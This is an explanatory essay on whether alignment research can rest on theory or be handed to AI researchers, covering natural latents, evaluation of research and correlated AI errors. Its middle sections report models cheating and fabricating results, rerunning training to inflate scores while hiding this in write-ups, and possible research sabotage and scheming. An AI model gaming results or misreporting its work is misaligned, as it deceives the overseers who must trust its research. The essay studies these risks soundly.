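One concrete result in agent foundations is about whether an AI would have the same concepts as people. Wentworth and David Lorell study what they call natural latents. Suppose X and Y are measurements of two distant parts of the same container of gas. A natural latent is a quantity that meets two conditions:

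- Once you know the quantity, X tells you nothing more about Y.
- You can work out the quantity from X alone, and also from Y alone.

The temperature of the gas comes close to meeting both. Suppose a person describes the gas with a natural latent P, and an AI describes it with a natural latent Q. The AI could work out Q from X or from Y and get the same answer. But once P is known, X and Y are independent, so the two answers could not always match unless P already determined them. P therefore determines Q. By the same argument, Q determines P, so the person and the AI have the same concept, even if they represent it differently.

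Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for quantities that meet the conditions only approximately. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a specification in human terms, because the AI might have matching concepts. But the theorem assumes that the person and the AI make the same predictions about X and Y. It also doesn't show that "harm" or "honesty" comes as close to meeting the conditions as temperature does. Researchers would have to examine people and trained networks to find out.

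### Would a narrower theory do better?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which started much of the work on agent foundations, has largely given it up. Its researchers had thought neural networks were too hard to align, and saw the work as a bet on a different kind of AI. They thought the bet would probably fail but was worth making. In 2024 the institute parted ways with its agent foundations team, and it now focuses on persuading the public and governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

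*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* blames the lack of progress on a trade-off. If researchers assume more about future AI, they can discover more, but their conclusions are more likely to fail when AI changes. The essay argues that experimental alignment researchers assume too much if they expect future systems to resemble the language models of 2023, and that agent foundations researchers assume too little, since they suppose only that the systems will be agents of some kind. It places a science of deep learning between the two, based on the assumption that future systems will be neural networks.

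The "sharp left turn" in the essay's title is Soares's prediction that the habits that keep weaker AI systems aligned will stop working when capabilities leap ahead. The essay argues that such a leap is unlikely, using a theory of scaling laws in which networks learn many separate skills, starting with the most useful. If the usefulness of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k^1.5, the loss that remains after n skills is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so a network has to learn four times as many skills to halve its loss. A small set of skills that produced general intelligence would be so useful that networks would learn it early, not suddenly at the end.

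This argument shows how a theory of neural networks could bear on a question about much stronger systems. Its weak point is the assumption that networks can learn the skills in any order. If general intelligence depends on thousands of other skills, a network could not learn it early, however useful it was. The essay treats the theory as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence. Researchers can look for that evidence in existing networks, which is harder for a claim about every possible agent.

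The essay also argues that agent foundations research has focused more on which goals an AI should have than on how to get those goals into a trained network. Getting them in requires knowing which of many possible solutions training will favour. Singular learning theory, for instance, addresses this question directly.

A commenter replied that human values have to survive more than one change. Neural networks may overtake people first, but aligned networks might then design successors that work completely differently. A theory of neural networks would not cover those successors, and the commenter thought stopping before the second change would be as hard as stopping now. Agent foundations is meant to cover both changes, but has not yet produced a method developers can use for either.

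## Could AI systems do the research that humans cannot?

If experiments on weak systems no longer reliably guide work on stronger ones, and nobody has a theory to replace the experiments, people might still build AI systems that can work out what to do next. The leading AI companies say they are already building automated researchers, partly for this reason.

### The hand-over argument

Leike gives a short version of the argument in *Alignment is not solved*:

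1. A superintelligence would be so much smarter than people that aligning one directly may be extremely difficult.
2. People only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they can trust to do it well.
3. This model would be about as capable as its human colleagues and would work in their own field, so they could read and understand what it was doing.
4. If people are able to work out how to align a superintelligence, a model that matches them at research can work it out too.

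Carlsmith makes a similar case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that building a trustworthy AI researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could eventually build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also do it with the AI researcher's help, and probably much faster. With that help, they might also succeed where they would have failed alone. He adds that people can keep checking the AI's work after it matches the best human researchers, so they don't have to hand over everything at once.

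The argument holds only if people can read the research and models improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace. Leike expects both conditions to remain true until models reach about human level. When he wrote this in early 2026, Claude was already producing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts of models' behaviour. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

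Leike warns that automation could speed up work on capabilities and leave little time to align the resulting systems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 1* that more than 1,290 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 warning that automated AI research is close and that companies are moving towards it too fast. Carlsmith adds that a company might have an AI system that is good at research and still not give it enough computing power, or that human-level research might not be enough, however much of it is done.

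The premise that people can trust the model is the hardest to check. A model with aims of its own could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Even without such aims, it might cheat. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own safety documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheats on tasks and fabricates research results. METR tried to measure the length of software task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

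### Which research can people check?

Carlsmith thinks the success of a hand-over depends heavily on how well people can evaluate the research. Developers need good evaluations to train an AI researcher, and later to decide how far to rely on it. He sorts research by the checks available:

- In some research, the aim is to improve a number. Much work on capabilities is like this, and so is some alignment research, such as raising the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments.
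- Most science relies on experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Scientists still have to judge whether an experiment was a good one and what it means, but new data or a proof can settle many of their disagreements.
- In conceptual research, people have no decisive experiment or proof when they need the answer, so they can only think about the arguments. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates.

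This classification depends on how people check an idea, not on how much imagination it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

Conceptual research is the hardest kind to hand over to AI systems because people struggle to agree on which answers are right, and often on which work is good. Alignment researchers disagree about the value of existing work in their field, so it is unclear whose standards an AI system's research should meet. If developers train a model on their own flawed judgements, it may learn to produce arguments that appeal to their biases.

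When the evidence for a claim is weak, people often judge it partly by who made it. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem clever enough to have invented it. That reasoning doesn't work for an AI system that could easily invent one. Researchers also usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they have less reason to think so about a model.

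Developers can't safely test a method on a superintelligence before relying on it, so the decision to rely on it always rests partly on argument. That part is small while experimental results carry over well from one model to the next, but it would become much larger if they stopped carrying over. People would then most want AI help with conceptual research, which is the work they are least able to check.

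Carlsmith would begin by automating experimental alignment research, because experiments on AI models are fast and people have a good record of evaluating experimental science. The automated researchers could then look for better ways to judge arguments. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical papers and test whether a debate between two AI systems helps people notice them. They could also train a model only on text written before a certain date and check its predictions about later events.

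Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers could build a trustworthy AI researcher in this way without making major conceptual advances themselves, much as they could build an AI physicist without doing a lot of physics. But these tests require questions with known answers. To trust the AI on other questions, people would have to assume that its good judgement carries over to them. Carlsmith suggests studying this by training models on easy problems and testing them on harder ones that people can still check. This is a sensible way to gather evidence, but people would still have to extrapolate from the results to problems they cannot check.

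### How well does AI do research now?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU hours and a strong existing method to improve on. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

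On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. But the method also slowed training, and part of the gain came from changes that Epoch had not allowed. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. In the full report under the same title (Owen, 2026), Fable 5's figure is 2%, effectively no improvement.

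Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's scores vary by chance around an average, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average. Both models' written reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

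Epoch also tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so, but still did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. These models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they did not have to come up with it. Epoch has tested only one human invention so far, and others may be easier to match.

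That test gave the models a number to improve, whereas Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions with no agreed score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

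The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but had no complaints about the engineering. The agents repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed human help with only one software fault. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question before the study about whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, 9 expected that they would.

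The agents did much worse at deciding what to do. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no approach of this kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

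Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, most of the failures recurred when GPT-5.6 Sol used different software to try the question about tables.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that people will find AI research easy to read. Both reviewers said the writing made it hard to tell what the agents had done or what mattered, even though the agents had already revised their papers for clarity. The reviewers could still recognise bad research, but doing so took experts who had spent months on the same question.

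Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Sol reported its negative result honestly, although it had concealed its repeated runs in Epoch's test. The difference may be because Epoch gave Sol a score to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper, but there were too few runs to establish this. If so, giving alignment research clear numerical targets would make it easier to automate but also give models more opportunity to cheat.

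AI has advanced much faster on problems with a reliable check. Agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at training strong models on weak models' labels, and they have proved famous conjectures. A hard proof may need a very original idea, so a lack of creativity cannot fully explain the failures of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Those agents had only advice, which they used badly, whereas a model working on mathematics can use a program to check its proof immediately.

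Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. All three also worked on the study with Kirgis, so their paper is not independent support for that study's conclusion. Their evidence shows a gap, but to show that it is growing they would have to repeat the open-ended tests on later models, which they plan to do. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on Epoch's task than models would have a year earlier.

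### When AI researchers share their mistakes

A reader of Leike's essay objected that science is reliable because different groups work separately, make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model did most of the research, they might all make the same mistake, and no independent group would catch it. People could not solve this by checking only the important decisions, because small judgements are made throughout the work. Even a model that only writes code has to choose what to plot and which patterns to mention.

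*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) develops this objection. It assumes that the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything. In the plan it examines, each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next is scheming, and developers release the next model only if the estimate is low enough. The paper argues that the estimate could be badly wrong even if every piece of research behind it were sound.

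They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose researchers start out thinking there is a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results mean nothing. The probability is then

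0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%

which is about 50 times higher. Another hundred papers that relied on the same theory could not bring it below 5%.

Human researchers share assumptions too. Most physicists of the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. But Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Copies of a model have the same parameters and training data. As Wentworth also argued, training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. And they may produce more research than anyone has time to check properly.

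People might not get a second try if an optimistic estimate led to the release of a dangerous model, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Griffin, also of AISI, argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that developers can automate a task more easily if they can try something, safely see what happens and adjust. Alignment may have fewer such tasks than capabilities research, and could therefore fall behind.

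Nobody has measured how closely the mistakes of AI systems doing research coincide. The study by Kirgis and colleagues provides a little evidence on both sides. Models from two companies failed in much the same ways, so using several companies' models may protect against mistakes less than people hope. But AI reviewers spotted many of the faults the human experts found most serious, which suggests that a model reviewing a paper can recognise mistakes it makes in its own research. However, the AI reviewers were never given a good paper to judge, so they might have rejected that too.

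Debate between AI systems would not solve the whole problem, because existing versions give the judge no method for combining pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest having AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. This would reduce the number of overlapping results, but people would have to trust the AI's choice of what to keep.

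### Can cheap experiments replace research taste?

Researchers use "taste" to mean intuition about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Leike thinks AI systems doing research could partly do without it. They could try many ideas, including ones that a good researcher would dismiss, then keep the promising results and repeat them many times. He also says that decisions requiring taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. Those decisions still matter, because a poor choice of question can waste months of good engineering.

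Whether an AI can make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas depends largely on how well it can test them. Suppose it tries 10,000 ideas, of which 1% are good, and its test passes 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the useless ones. Then 90 good ideas and 495 useless ones will pass, so 85% of its apparent discoveries will be useless. If better taste raised the share of good ideas to 10%, only a third of the apparent discoveries would be useless. Without better taste, repeating the test once on the ideas that passed would reduce the useless share from 85% to about a quarter, as long as the second result was independent of the first. But if the useless ideas passed because of a flaw in the test, they would pass again every time.

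A proof checker lets almost nothing false through, so an AI can make a huge number of bad guesses without spoiling the results. The August study by Chen and colleagues also had a fairly good filter, because each fix had to work on several benchmarks. In other sciences, finding out which ideas are right may take longer than producing them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls this a new bottleneck.

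Experiments also have to take little computing power, and in AI it is mainly those on small models that do. Some of the most valuable changes, such as the switch to the Transformer, show most of their benefit only at large scale, where a company can run few experiments and has to choose them well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. It adds that computing power could become a more important limit as AI removes others.

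The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed because their data was too narrow to answer the questions. They had plenty of money left to run more experiments, but doing so on the same data would not have helped.

Developers may be able to train models to have better research taste. Leike suggests fine-tuning them on examples of good research decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the reward for reinforcement learning. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion article to their study, says the team will keep testing how quickly such training overcomes current weaknesses. Good examples and reliable reviewers are easiest to find where people can already tell good research from bad. To align a superintelligence by trying many ideas and keeping the best, AI researchers would need a test that passes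 only methods that work on a superintelligence, and they would have to develop that test without a superintelligence to try it on.
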